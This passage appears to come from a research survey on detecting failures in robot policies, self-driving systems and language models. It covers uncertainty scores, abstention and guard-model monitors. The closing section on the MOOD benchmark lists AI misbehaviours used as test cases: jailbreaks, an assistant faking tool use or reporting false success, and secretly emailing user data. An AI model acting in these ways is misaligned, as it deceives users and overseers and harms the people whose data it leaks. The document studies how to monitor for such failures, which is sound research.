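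This calculation doesn't use failed runs, so a monitor could miss every failure and still satisfy the bound. The bound also doesn't cover successful runs in changed scenes, which are the harmless novelty a monitor shouldn't flag.

The guarantee also depends on the number of calibration runs. With 10 runs, the formula works only if $\delta$ is at least 1/11, or about 9%, because any lower value gives position 11 in a list of 10. Römer and colleagues calibrated their two real-robot tasks on 10 runs and averaged the results over values of $\delta$ from 1% to 10%, so there is no guarantee for most of those values.

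Their best results also come from a different threshold, which they compute separately for each time step and which the bound does not cover. Every step is another chance for a false alarm. If successful runs had 20 independent steps, each with a 5% false alarm rate, 64% of those runs would set off at least one alarm. Successive scores resemble each other, so the real share is smaller.

If two monitors each have a false alarm rate of at most $\delta$, requiring both to raise an alarm keeps the combined rate at or below $\delta$, while accepting an alarm from either can raise it to $2\delta$.

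### Both alarms or either one

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on the three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair under a table. Balanced accuracy averaged 0.67 for the novelty score alone, 0.74 for the action score alone, and 0.78 for the two together. The best rival method reached 0.69. The researchers chose each method's window length and threshold type by its results on these same tasks, so all the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

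In the simulated tasks, adding the novelty score hardly helped. The combination scored 0.66 in sorting, compared with 0.65 for the action score alone, and the two were equal in stacking and PushT. Nearly all the gain came from the real tasks, where balanced accuracy rose from 0.82 to 0.85 for the rope and from 0.80 to 0.96 for the chair. Each real task had only 20 test runs, while the simulated ones had 300 to 800, so the evidence for combining the scores is limited.

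The case for using the policy's actions is stronger. The action score outperformed perfect novelty detection in all three simulated tasks, though only narrowly in sorting. In stacking, the novelty score also outperformed perfect novelty detection, at 0.70 compared with 0.59. It can do so because a robot's own mistakes can take it into unfamiliar states even when nobody has changed the scene.

The next table compares the two ways of combining the alarms. Detection time is the share of the maximum run length that had passed when the alarm came, averaged over the failures the monitor caught.

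| Rule | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes cleared | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Separate for each step | 91% | 65% | 0.30 |
| Both | Conformal, varies over time | 72% | 84% | 0.47 |
| Both | Conformal, constant | 59% | 87% | 0.45 |
| Either | Separate for each step | 100% | 5% | 0.02 |
| Either | Conformal, varies over time | 98% | 18% | 0.08 |
| Either | Conformal, constant | 93% | 43% | 0.20 |

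With separate thresholds for each step, the "either" rule catches every failure, and very early. But it also flags 95% of successful runs, so it is not much better than an alarm that goes off at the start of every run. It is fairer to compare settings with similar recall. "Either" with a constant threshold catches 93% of failures, and "both" with separate thresholds catches 91%. Of these two, "both" wrongly flags 22 percentage points fewer of the successful runs, but its warnings come later by a tenth of the maximum run length.

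Which rule is better depends on the costs. Let $\pi$ be the share of runs that fail, $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of a missed failure and $C_{\text{false}}$ the cost of a false alarm. Leaving timing aside, switching from "both" to "either" with separate thresholds pays off if

$$0.09\,\pi\, C_{\text{miss}} > 0.60\,(1-\pi)\, C_{\text{false}}.$$

If the robot fails in 10% of runs, a missed failure has to be more than 60 times as bad as a false alarm. That may be true for a robot that assists in surgery, where early warnings are valuable too. It is unlikely in a warehouse, where a misplaced object does little harm and a person has to check every alarm.

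### When a new scene sets off every alarm

FAIL-Detect, the method by Xu and colleagues, can work from the observation alone. In its best-performing version, a flow model trained on embeddings from successful runs turns each new embedding into noise $z$. The score is $\|z\|^2$, which should be higher for unfamiliar embeddings, and it was the most consistent of the nine scores Xu and colleagues compared. Picking the best of FAIL-Detect's scores for each test in hindsight gives an average balanced accuracy of about 0.76 in simulation and 0.74 on real robots.

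The real robots had to fold a towel or clean up a spill. The changed scenes contained a crumpled towel next to a blue spatula, or a green towel where the training data had only white and grey ones. With thresholds set on familiar scenes, most methods did worse in the changed ones, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Setting the threshold on successful runs from the changed scene worked better, but a developer would have to collect such runs for every new setting.

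Xu and colleagues suggest that some of these successes should perhaps count as failures, because the robot was often slow or jerky. This is reasonable where the quality of the movement matters. It also means a monitor's false alarm rate depends on how strictly the developer defines success.

Agia and colleagues found an even clearer case in the box-closing task. When they changed the size of the box, the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs. But monitors that measured distance between embeddings flagged all of these successes, whether the embeddings came from the policy's own encoder or from general-purpose image networks. The same monitors had cleared at least 95% of successes in familiar scenes.

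### Erratic failures and steady ones

Sentinel, the monitor that Agia and colleagues propose, doesn't use novelty at all. Successive chunks overlap, because the robot plans again before it has carried out the whole chunk. A policy that is coping should give similar predictions for the overlapping part, while a failing one may switch back and forth between plans. Sentinel samples a batch of chunks at each planning step and adds up the differences:

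$$\eta_t = \sum_{j} \hat D(\bar\pi_j, \tilde\pi_{j+1}).$$

Here $\bar\pi_j$ is the distribution of the overlapping actions predicted at planning step $j$, $\tilde\pi_{j+1}$ is the distribution predicted for the same actions one step later, and $\hat D$ is a statistical distance between the two. In the changed box-closing scenes, this score flagged 99% of failures and raised no alarm on 93% of successes.

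A policy can also be consistently wrong, for example by standing still or putting an object in the wrong place. In tests where most failures were of this kind, the consistency score caught only 44% of the failures. Sentinel therefore adds a vision-language model, which uses a video of the run so far and a description of the task to classify whether the robot is making progress. An alarm from either part stops the robot. Together they caught 93% of the failures, while the false alarm rate rose by only 7%. The vision-language model Agia and colleagues used in 2024 took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is acceptable when the robot is standing still but too slow when it is about to hit something.

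The "either" rule works well in Sentinel and badly in FIPER because Sentinel's two parts catch different failures and each rarely raises a false alarm. On a real robot pushing a chair, the consistency score caught 8 of 10 failures, the vision-language model caught 9, and the two together caught all 10, with one false alarm in 10 successes. A "both" rule would miss any failure that only one part can detect. For the same reason, FIPER may miss a failure in which the policy confidently does the wrong thing.

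The consistency score did less well in Römer and colleagues' tests, with a balanced accuracy of 0.71 on the PushT recordings from Agia and colleagues, compared with more than 0.90 in the original study. Römer and colleagues applied it to a window of recent steps instead of the whole run, which probably explains much of the difference. They also argue that the score rises when a policy commits to one of several good options, because the predictions before and after that moment differ.

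Other methods look for the same two kinds of failure using fewer resources. *Progress Probes* estimates the robot's progress from the policy's internal features and raises an alarm when the robot falls behind a normal run. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines the consistency of successive chunks with the distance between activations, and doesn't need repeated sampling or failed runs.

### Learning from failed runs

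Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are general-purpose robot policies that follow written instructions. People often give them tasks that were not in their training data, so novelty is a particularly weak sign of failure. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on a VLA's internal features to predict whether a run will fail. The training requires both successful and failed runs, but each run needs only one label.

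The table gives the AUROC for detecting failed runs, averaged over four simulated tests. "New tasks" are tasks absent from the detector's training data.

| Score | Known tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of sampled actions | 0.713 | 0.708 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.803 | 0.675 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.813 | 0.739 |
| SAFE, adding up step scores | 0.814 | 0.780 |
| SAFE, recurrent network | 0.823 | 0.770 |

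On known tasks, distance works about as well as SAFE. On new ones, the Mahalanobis distance loses about two fifths of its advantage over chance, even though the distance scores also used failed runs, measuring whether an embedding was closer to those or to the successful ones. The variance of the actions detects failure almost as well on new tasks as on known ones, but it was weaker on the known ones. The first version of SAFE adds up its outputs over the run, so its score may partly reflect the run's length, like other running totals. The recurrent version doesn't add them up and does nearly as well, so length can't fully explain SAFE's performance.

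If every step of a failed run is labelled "failure", a detector can learn to recognise the result of the failure instead of the warning signs. When a robot drops a cup early on, for example, most of the steps with that label show a cup already on the floor. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, therefore had people mark the moment of failure and trained their detector, VLA-TuG, on the steps before it. At the same false alarm rate, VLA-TuG improved early detection by up to 30% over the strongest learned baseline.

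Failed runs also make it possible to bound missed failures. VLA-TuG looks for a threshold that satisfies

$$P(\text{false alarm rate} \le \alpha \ \text{ and } \ \text{early recall} \ge \beta) \ge 1-\delta,$$

where early recall counts only alarms that come no later than the failure. This takes a fair number of failures. To show with 95% confidence that a fixed threshold catches at least 90% of them, a developer needs at least 29 failed runs, even if the monitor misses none, because $0.9^{29}$ is just under 0.05. Collecting them on a real robot can be expensive or dangerous.

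The guarantee still assumes that conditions stay the same. Where VLA-TuG could certify a threshold, both limits held on familiar tasks in every repetition. On new tasks, the false alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of repetitions, compared with at most 21% for the other detectors.

### Disagreement between copies of a policy

Another option is to compare slightly different versions of the same policy. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, argue that for modern general-purpose policies, novelty alone is not a reliable sign of failure. They fine-tune the same policy twice on the same data, in different random orders. Each copy turns noise into actions by following a learned velocity field $v$ from time $s = 0$ to $s = 1$, and the score compares the two fields at $N$ points $x_\ell$ along the way:

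$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell} \frac{s_\ell}{1-s_\ell}\,\big\|v_1(x_\ell) - v_2(x_\ell)\big\|^2.$$

The full score averages this over several starting points and over paths from both copies. It compares the copies at the same points, so a choice between left and right doesn't count as disagreement if both copies have learned both options.

This score correctly raised no alarm on 81% of successful runs, compared with 58% and 54% for two novelty scores, one of them FIPER's. Its balanced accuracy was 0.72, while FIPER's action entropy scored 0.61, down from 0.74 on single-task policies. On the real robot, using two copies made each planning step take 1.53 times as long. Using four copies raised balanced accuracy there from 0.73 to 0.78, but planning took 2.48 times as long.

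Lee and Har avoid the extra training with perturbation-based failure detection (PFD). They add random noise to some of the policy's weight matrices:

$$W^{(k)} = W_0 + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}}}\, A^{(k)} \big(B^{(k)}\big)^\top.$$

Here $W_0$ is the original matrix, $d_{\text{in}}$ is the size of its input, $A^{(k)}$ and $B^{(k)}$ are narrow random matrices, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. The original policy and four altered versions each produce a chunk from the same starting noise, and the score is the variance across the five chunks. If training has determined what the policy does in a situation, small changes to the weights should have little effect on the chunk.

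Lee and Har tested this in 6,000 simulated runs in changed scenes. Averaging their AUROC figures for each kind of change gives:

| Score | Objects moved | Surroundings changed | Objects look different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random network distillation | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Variance of sampled actions | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Action-chunk entropy | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| PFD | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

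PFD could detect some failures in which the policy looked confident. When the robot put the bowl where the plate used to be, PFD's score crossed its threshold before the failure. But in one group of tasks with moved objects, where the policy succeeded in only 21% of runs, even PFD reached only 0.64. The altered versions may have produced the same wrong movement, as members of an ensemble sometimes do.

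On a real robot, novelty detection identified failures better than PFD did. Lee and Har trained a policy to put a green cup in a box and tested it with a black one. Random network distillation had an AUROC of 0.948, compared with 0.862 for PFD. Because every test run used the black cup, the new colour alone couldn't distinguish failures from successes. The detector must have responded to other differences between the runs, such as the robot drifting into positions that no successful run had covered. Lee and Har suggest that novelty and failure go together more closely when a policy has only one task.

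PFD needs no training, but its noise strength has to be tuned. Lee and Har chose the value for the real robot using 20 successful and 10 failed runs with the green cup. The best value there was 0.1, compared with 0.6 in simulation. Raising it to 0.3 on the real robot lowered the AUROC to 0.40, which is worse than chance.

### From autoencoders to ensembles in driving

Research on self-driving cars similarly moved from novelty to uncertainty. SelfOracle, from *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2020), monitors the camera images with an autoencoder and raises an alarm when the reconstruction error is unusually high. In a simulator with conditions such as rain, fog and snow, it predicted 77% of the times the car crashed or left the road, up to six seconds in advance.

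Grewal, Tonella and Stocco later compared such monitors with uncertainty scores in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024). Dropout and ensembles both did better than an autoencoder and a monitor based on the driving network's attention maps. Ensembles caught most failures without any false alarms, even with few members. These scores may suit steering better than grasping, because a marked lane usually allows only one sensible direction, so disagreement is less likely to reflect a choice between good options. That advantage would be smaller in traffic, where a car can reasonably either overtake or wait.

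## When a language model cannot answer the question

A language model can answer almost any question fluently, even when it has no way of knowing the answer. If someone asks where a little-known painter was born, the model may name a town as fluently as it would for Picasso. Researchers call such made-up answers hallucinations. They can occur because the model never learned the fact, or because the question leaves out something the answer depends on, such as a patient's weight in a question about a dose. In either case, the model would do better to abstain, look something up, ask for the missing detail or defer to a stronger model.

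The signals are of the same kinds as for classifiers and robots, but some of them look different when the output is text:

| Signal | Kind | How to compute it | Extra cost in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity of the subject | Input-side | Count page views or mentions | A lookup |
| Probe | Activation | Apply a small trained classifier to the hidden states | Almost none |
| Token probability | Decision | Average the log-probabilities of the answer's words | None |
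| P(True) | Decision | Ask the model whether its answer is true, and read the probability of "true" | One short query |
| Stated confidence | Decision | Ask the model for a percentage | One short query |
| Semantic entropy | Decision | Sample several answers and compare their meanings | Several more answers |

("Hidden states" is the usual name for a language model's activations.)

### Rare subjects and incomplete questions

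A model is more likely to learn a fact that appears often in its training text than one that appears once, so the popularity of a question's subject is a natural input-side signal. Mallen, Asai and colleagues tested this signal in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2023), measuring popularity by Wikipedia page views. The models they tested were much more accurate on popular subjects than on obscure ones, and larger models improved mainly on the popular ones. Mallen and colleagues then had the system search for a relevant text before answering only when the subject's popularity fell below a threshold. This worked better than searching every time, because a search can turn up a misleading text for a question the model would have answered correctly by itself.

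Like any input-side signal, popularity has the same value for every model. It also measures how well known the subject is rather than the specific fact, so it does not flag a question about an obscure detail of a famous person.

Missing information is a property of the question too. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, call a question $q$ with context $c$ answerable if

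$$|\mathcal F(c,q)| = 1,$$

where $\mathcal F(c,q)$ is the set of answers that the context supports. "A train covers 120 km in two hours. How fast is it?" has one answer. Without the distance, it has infinitely many. A novelty score is unlikely to notice the difference, because the incomplete question is still perfectly ordinary text. Noticing it takes some understanding of the question, so researchers mostly look for signs of it in the language model itself.

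### Signs inside the model before it answers

Some signs appear in a model's hidden states before it writes anything. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into separate features that are often easier to interpret. They found "known" features that were active when the question named a film or an athlete the model could recall facts about, and "unknown" features that were active for unfamiliar names. Strengthening an "unknown" feature made the model decline to answer questions about well-known subjects, while strengthening a "known" feature made it invent facts about unknown ones.

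Such a feature resembles a popularity score specific to the particular model. It still indicates only whether the model recognises the name, so a model can recognise a painter and get the birthplace wrong.

A probe can target the answer itself. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) is an early example. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), its classifiers used hidden states to predict whether a statement was true, and they did better than the probability of the text alone. The same review reports that Slobodkin and colleagues (2023) found signs that models represent whether a question is answerable even when they make up an answer.

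### Semantic entropy

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives each token a probability. For an answer $y_1, \dots, y_L$ to a question $x$, the simplest decision signal is the average

$$U(y) = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

Perplexity is $e^U$, so it ranks answers in the same order as $U$. A high value may mean that the model lacks the fact, or that the fact can be phrased in many ways. A model that always places the painter's birth in Lyon can still divide its probability among "Lyon", "In Lyon" and "She was born in Lyon".

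Semantic entropy removes the effect of phrasing. As *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, describes the method, the monitor samples $K$ answers to the same question. A second model then judges whether one answer follows from another, and two answers go into the same group if each follows from the other. With $M$ groups, and $n_k$ answers in group $k$, the score is

$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{M} \frac{n_k}{K} \log \frac{n_k}{K}.$$

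Suppose that out of ten answers, five name Lyon, three Marseille and two Nice. Then

$$H_{\text{sem}} = -(0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.2\ln 0.2) \approx 1.03 \text{ nats}.$$

A nat is the unit of entropy with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. Ten different towns would give the maximum score, $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ nats. If all ten answers name Marseille, the score is 0, the same as for ten correct answers. An ensemble also fails to detect a mistake that all its members make.

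Ten samples also give only a rough estimate. If the model would name a different town 10% of the time, ten samples miss this with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. *OpenHalDet* (2026), another benchmark, weights each answer by its probability, if the model provides it, rather than just counting the answers in each group.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues used semantic entropy in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) to find what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* notes that only some hallucinations are confabulations. For example, a model that has learned a popular misconception from its training text may repeat it every time.

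Sampling ten answers takes a lot of compute, so Kossen and colleagues (2024) trained Semantic Entropy Probes, which estimate semantic entropy from the model's hidden states instead. The probes are trained to predict entropy rather than correctness, so even a perfect one would give a low score to a mistake that the model makes consistently. A probe trained on labelled errors could in principle do better.

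### Which signal finds wrong answers

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, an early comparison on summaries and translations, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) found that perplexity was a reasonable guide to quality on familiar kinds of text but a poor detector of unfamiliar ones. A distance between embeddings detected unfamiliar text much better. Combining the two worked best for choosing which outputs to keep after the kind of text changed. Image classifiers show a similar pattern.

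*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares four signals on the same factual questions: token probability, P(True), semantic entropy and a probe trained on right and wrong answers. It uses three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of questions, including PopQA, which Mallen and colleagues built to cover obscure as well as popular subjects. The models had to answer from memory, and a monitor then withheld the answers with the lowest confidence.

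Token probability was the weakest signal. In a first round of tests, 59% of the answers withheld based on token probability were wrong, compared with 85% for semantic entropy. Suppose a model gets half of 1,000 questions wrong and the monitor withholds 300 answers. At those rates, the error rate among the remaining 700 would fall from 50% to 46% with token probability and to 35% with semantic entropy.

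Semantic entropy and the probe performed nearly equally well. When both monitors accepted the same share of answers, the average error rate was 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points lower with semantic entropy. The probe needs labelled answers for training but requires much less computation in use. It was also more reliable after Zhang and colleagues trained each model further to answer more accurately. In one model, Llama-3.1-8B, this training often made the other three signals much worse at finding errors. The probe still worked well because they refitted it to the new hidden states. A developer who updates a model should therefore expect to recalibrate its monitor.

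The best signal also depends on the kind of error. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes confabulations from wrong answers that vary between samples, so it evidently uses "confabulation" differently from Farquhar and colleagues. Of the uncertainty signals, those from hidden states detected confabulations best, and verbal expressions of uncertainty detected them worst. In one setting, uncertainty-based methods missed about half the confabulations.

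The same paper found that these methods scored highest on replies that openly expressed uncertainty. Readers can spot a reply such as "I'm not sure" without a detector, so a benchmark that counts these replies as hallucinations makes detectors look more useful than they are.

Combining signals helps detect some errors. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reports that token probabilities and semantic entropy miss different errors, and proposes a detector that uses both across all the sampled answers. Mistakes that the model makes consistently and with high probability are still hard to detect.

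### New topics and other languages

A detector that works on one set of questions may not work on another. *CrossHallu* (2026) looked at entropy on an Arabic version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. For most models, the values for hallucinated and correct answers overlapped substantially. The paper attributes this to the variety of possible word forms in Arabic, which entropy also reflects. This is the same phrasing problem that semantic entropy is meant to remove, though doing so requires the model comparing the answers to be good at Arabic.

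Thresholds can also fail to transfer. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of small open models. P(True) is not an accurate probability by itself, so Moon calibrated it on labelled trivia questions and accepted an answer only if the calibrated value was above 75%. On PopQA, this rule accepted 29% of the answers. Under a scoring system where answering is worthwhile only with at least a 75% chance of being right, the models would have scored higher by answering nothing.

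When the rule was calibrated on PopQA and applied to trivia, it accepted fewer answers than it could have but did no clear harm. Moon's PopQA questions came in equal numbers from each tenth of the popularity range, so many were about obscure subjects. A P(True) score that corresponded to 75% accuracy on trivia presumably corresponded to lower accuracy on PopQA. A developer who has to calibrate on one kind of question and deploy on another should probably calibrate on the harder kind.

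### Agents that can ask a larger model

A language model acting as an agent makes many decisions in a row, so it can get help with individual steps. In *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026), an agent used a small, cheap model for most steps and a large one when the small one was uncertain. One test environment was ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. At each step, the agent writes out its reasoning and then chooses a command from a list.

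GPT-5.2 labeled 2,411 steps as helpful or unhelpful, and these labels were used to find the best signal. The average entropy of the tokens in the command identified unhelpful steps with an AUROC of 0.710, compared with 0.684 for perplexity and 0.665 for semantic entropy. Token entropy measured on the reasoning instead of the command had an AUROC of only 0.596. Semantic entropy probably loses its advantage here because a command has to match an item on the list exactly, so there are no differences in phrasing to remove.

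With the threshold set to allow about five calls to the large model per task, deferral based on perplexity completed 80.8% of the ALFWorld tasks for about \$16. The small model was Qwen3-80B and the large one was GPT-5.2, which completed 78.3% on its own for about \$45.

Random deferral was a strong baseline, as in the reinforcement learning studies. It completed 77.0% of the tasks with about the same number of calls. Piatrashyn and colleagues report that uncertainty-based deferral beat random deferral in every combination of models and environments, but in this one the gap was only about 1.3 times its standard error. In MiniGrid, where the agent has to fetch a key and open a door, the small model succeeded in 85.5% of runs alone, 93.0% with random deferral and 95.0% with perplexity-based deferral. Most of the gain therefore came from occasionally calling a better model, although perplexity-based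 deferral needed about a fifth fewer calls.

Timing may be part of the reason. In ALFWorld, most calls triggered by uncertainty came late in the task. Piatrashyn and colleagues explain that the small model becomes more uncertain as a failing attempt continues. Similarly, the CoinRun agent asked for help only after it had run past the coin. Late calls also cost more, because the prompt contains the whole history of the task.

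Agents often pass results to other components, and the uncertainty in those results can be lost. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, give the example of an agent choosing between three search queries. The entropy is 0.23 nats if the queries' probabilities are 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and 1.10 nats if they are 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. In both cases the agent submits the first query, so the search tool receives the same text.

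One experiment measured how much information about a model's uncertainty is lost when it passes on an answer. A model with 1.5 billion parameters answered each question 20 times using a web search. Each question was labelled as certain or uncertain according to the semantic entropy of the answers. A classifier then predicted this label from what the model passed on. It did best when it received the hidden states along with the answer, and less well with the answer alone, a numerical score or a description of the uncertainty in words.

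The labels come from the model's own semantic entropy, so the experiment shows that hidden states preserve uncertainty that the answer loses, but not that they reveal mistakes, particularly ones the model makes consistently. Passing on hidden states also requires access to the model's internals and a receiving component that can use those states, so it won't work in many systems that combine models from different companies.

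### Noticing a gap and still answering

A model may also fail to act on its own uncertainty. Gu and colleagues tested this with questions that lacked a necessary piece of information. Several leading models answered complete questions well, but abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of the incomplete ones. (AbstentionBench, a broader collection of unanswerable questions, is a common test for the same problem.)

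To distinguish noticing a gap from abstaining, another language model read the written reasoning of two open reasoning models and judged whether it recognised that something was missing. After reinforcement learning on incomplete questions, one of the two, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, abstained in 63.6% of cases, up from 21.1% before the training, but its reasoning identified the gap in 77.8%. In at least 14% of cases, then, the reasoning identified the gap and the model answered anyway, so a monitor that reads only the final answer would miss the warning.

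The remedy, Judge-Then-Solve, requires the model to judge whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it. If it judges the question unanswerable, it has to stop and abstain. After training with this format, the models abstained in nearly 100% of the cases in which they had detected the gap.

This doesn't solve the problem of missing knowledge, and the reward may make it worse. On a complete question, the task reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for abstaining, so a model that doesn't know the answer scores higher by guessing than by abstaining.

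Other methods train models to abstain when they lack the fact. R-Tuning does so with examples that have "I don't know" as the right response. TruthRL uses reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and, in its standard form, 0 for abstaining. Zhang and colleagues asked whether such training makes a model better at choosing which questions to decline, or just better at answering. If the original model is wrong on a share $r_0$ of all questions and the new system answers a share $c$, its error rate on the questions it answers is

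$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}.$$

$G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong. Declining questions at random gives $G_{\text{dis}} = r_0$ on average, where $r_0$ is the original model's error rate, and so leaves the error rate unchanged.

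TruthRL had a lower error rate than semantic entropy applied to the original model. But its $G_{\text{dis}}$ was 84.3%, and that of semantic entropy was 84.6%. The advantage came from answering better. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the models only for accuracy and left abstention to a separate monitor. The table gives error rates in percent, averaged over the nine combinations of model and question set. Each column compares systems that answer the same share of questions as the method named at the top. (UCPO is another reinforcement learning method.)

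| System | R-Tuning | TruthRL | UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The named method itself | 29.0 | 26.9 | 32.0 |
| Original model, semantic entropy | 23.6 | 31.3 | 24.6 |
| Original model, probe | 24.8 | 31.5 | 26.1 |
| Model trained for accuracy, semantic entropy | 22.8 | 27.4 | 25.5 |
| Model trained for accuracy, probe | 20.9 | 26.0 | 22.6 |

The accuracy-trained model with a probe did best in every column, though its lead over TruthRL was small. A separate monitor also lets the developer change the threshold later, whereas a model trained to abstain has a fixed rate of answering.

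### Scoring rules that reward guessing

Many tests of factual knowledge give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 5% chance of being right then earns 0.05 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues argue that such tests reward guessing. They propose, as Moon explains, to put a different rule in the prompt, under which a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention $t$ points. A model whose answer is right with probability $p$ should then answer only if $p > t$. Charging a penalty for wrong answers and giving nothing for abstaining leads to the same decisions, since

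$$p - \frac{t}{1-t}(1-p) > 0 \quad\text{exactly when}\quad p > t.$$

At $t = 0.75$, for example, a wrong answer costs three points.

Kalai and colleagues tested their rule on four frontier models. The models abstained more often as $t$ rose, but when $t$ was 0.75 or 0.9, all four scored lower than a system that always abstains.

The small open models that Moon tested did not follow the rule. How often they abstained depended on the wording of the prompt, not the stakes. With the rule alone in the prompt, at $t = 0.75$, they abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising $t$ from 0.5 to 0.9 slightly lowered the abstention rate, by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. Eight other open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, also barely responded to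 $t$.

Stated confidence was not much help either. The models nearly always reported very high confidence, and they answered only about 6 percentage points more often when it was above the threshold than when it was below.

Applying the threshold outside the model worked better, at least with calibration on the same kind of questions. At $t = 0.5$, a threshold on recalibrated P(True) accepted 46% of the answers, of which 71% were correct. Its gain over always abstaining was about two fifths of what a perfect detector would have gained. At the higher thresholds, it had little or no advantage over the "I abstain" line.

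Moon also trained one model, OLMo 3 7B, to take the threshold into account. At $t = 0.75$, the trained model answered 1% of the questions, but it answered more than 93% when Moon added the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words".

Training rewards have a similar problem. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention $a$, then answering has the higher expected reward when the probability of being correct is above $(1+a)/2$. Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL models with $a$ set to −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which put this threshold at 25%, 50% and 75%. In eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points across the three settings, though it should have varied widely.

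Some of the strongest current models still guess often. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge across many topics that measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the correct answer. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. GPT-6.2 Astra guessed this often even though it answered a larger share of questions correctly than any other model except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The firm's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes the gains of Google's Gemini 4 Argon on its overall index partly to fewer hallucinations.

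The guessing rate doesn't show whether a model declines the right questions, because a model that declined everything would have a rate of zero. It also has to be read together with accuracy. Suppose one model answers 70% of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, while another answers 40% correctly and guesses wrongly on 11% of the rest. The first gives wrong answers to about 18% of all questions and the second to about 7%. If a correct answer earns one point and an abstention earns none, the first model scores higher as long as the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 2.7 points. A penalty that small is probably appropriate for a pub quiz but probably not for questions about drug doses.

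## Unusual prompts and unusual responses in language model monitoring

A language model can also fail by doing harm. It may give dangerous instructions, praise a terrible plan, or tell a user that a task succeeded when it failed. Many developers therefore run a guard model alongside the assistant. A guard model is a classifier, usually itself a language model, that estimates the probability that a prompt, a response or a whole conversation is unsafe. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the system blocks the response or sends the conversation to a person. Examples include Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard.

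Guard models learn from labelled conversations, so they can be out of their depth too. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared guards on public test prompts and on newly written ones. The best guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, although another guard lost only 6.5 percentage points.

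A change of format can have a similar effect. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) found in *UniGuard* that guards trained on prompts and responses often fail on records of what an AI agent did. The guards' confidence is a poor indicator of these failures. For every public guard they tested, the average gap between confidence and accuracy exceeded 30 percentage points on at least one unfamiliar format.

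New topics in a familiar format may be easier for a guard model to handle. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports that leaving four risk topics out of a guard's training made little difference on three of them, but accuracy on the fourth, copyright violations, dropped to 62.2%.

### A benchmark with a restricted training set

Public guards have been trained on so much safety data that researchers struggle to find failures that are new to them. Any they do find will probably be in the next version's training data. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by training their own guards on deliberately limited data. Their benchmark is MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

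The guard's training set has 85,164 conversations. The prompts come from HH-RLHF, a public collection for training helpful and harmless assistants. One language model wrote responses with varying degrees of harmful intent, and another judged how harmful the responses were. Seven test sets contain failures that are not in the training data.

Four of them have unfamiliar prompts:

- **Jailbreaks:** an unusual prompt gets the assistant to comply with a harmful request.
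- **Missing tools:** the assistant pretends to have a tool it lacks, or reports success after a tool returned an error.
- **Hidden tool use:** the assistant secretly does something extra, such as emailing the user's data to someone.
- **Insecure code:** the assistant writes code with security holes.

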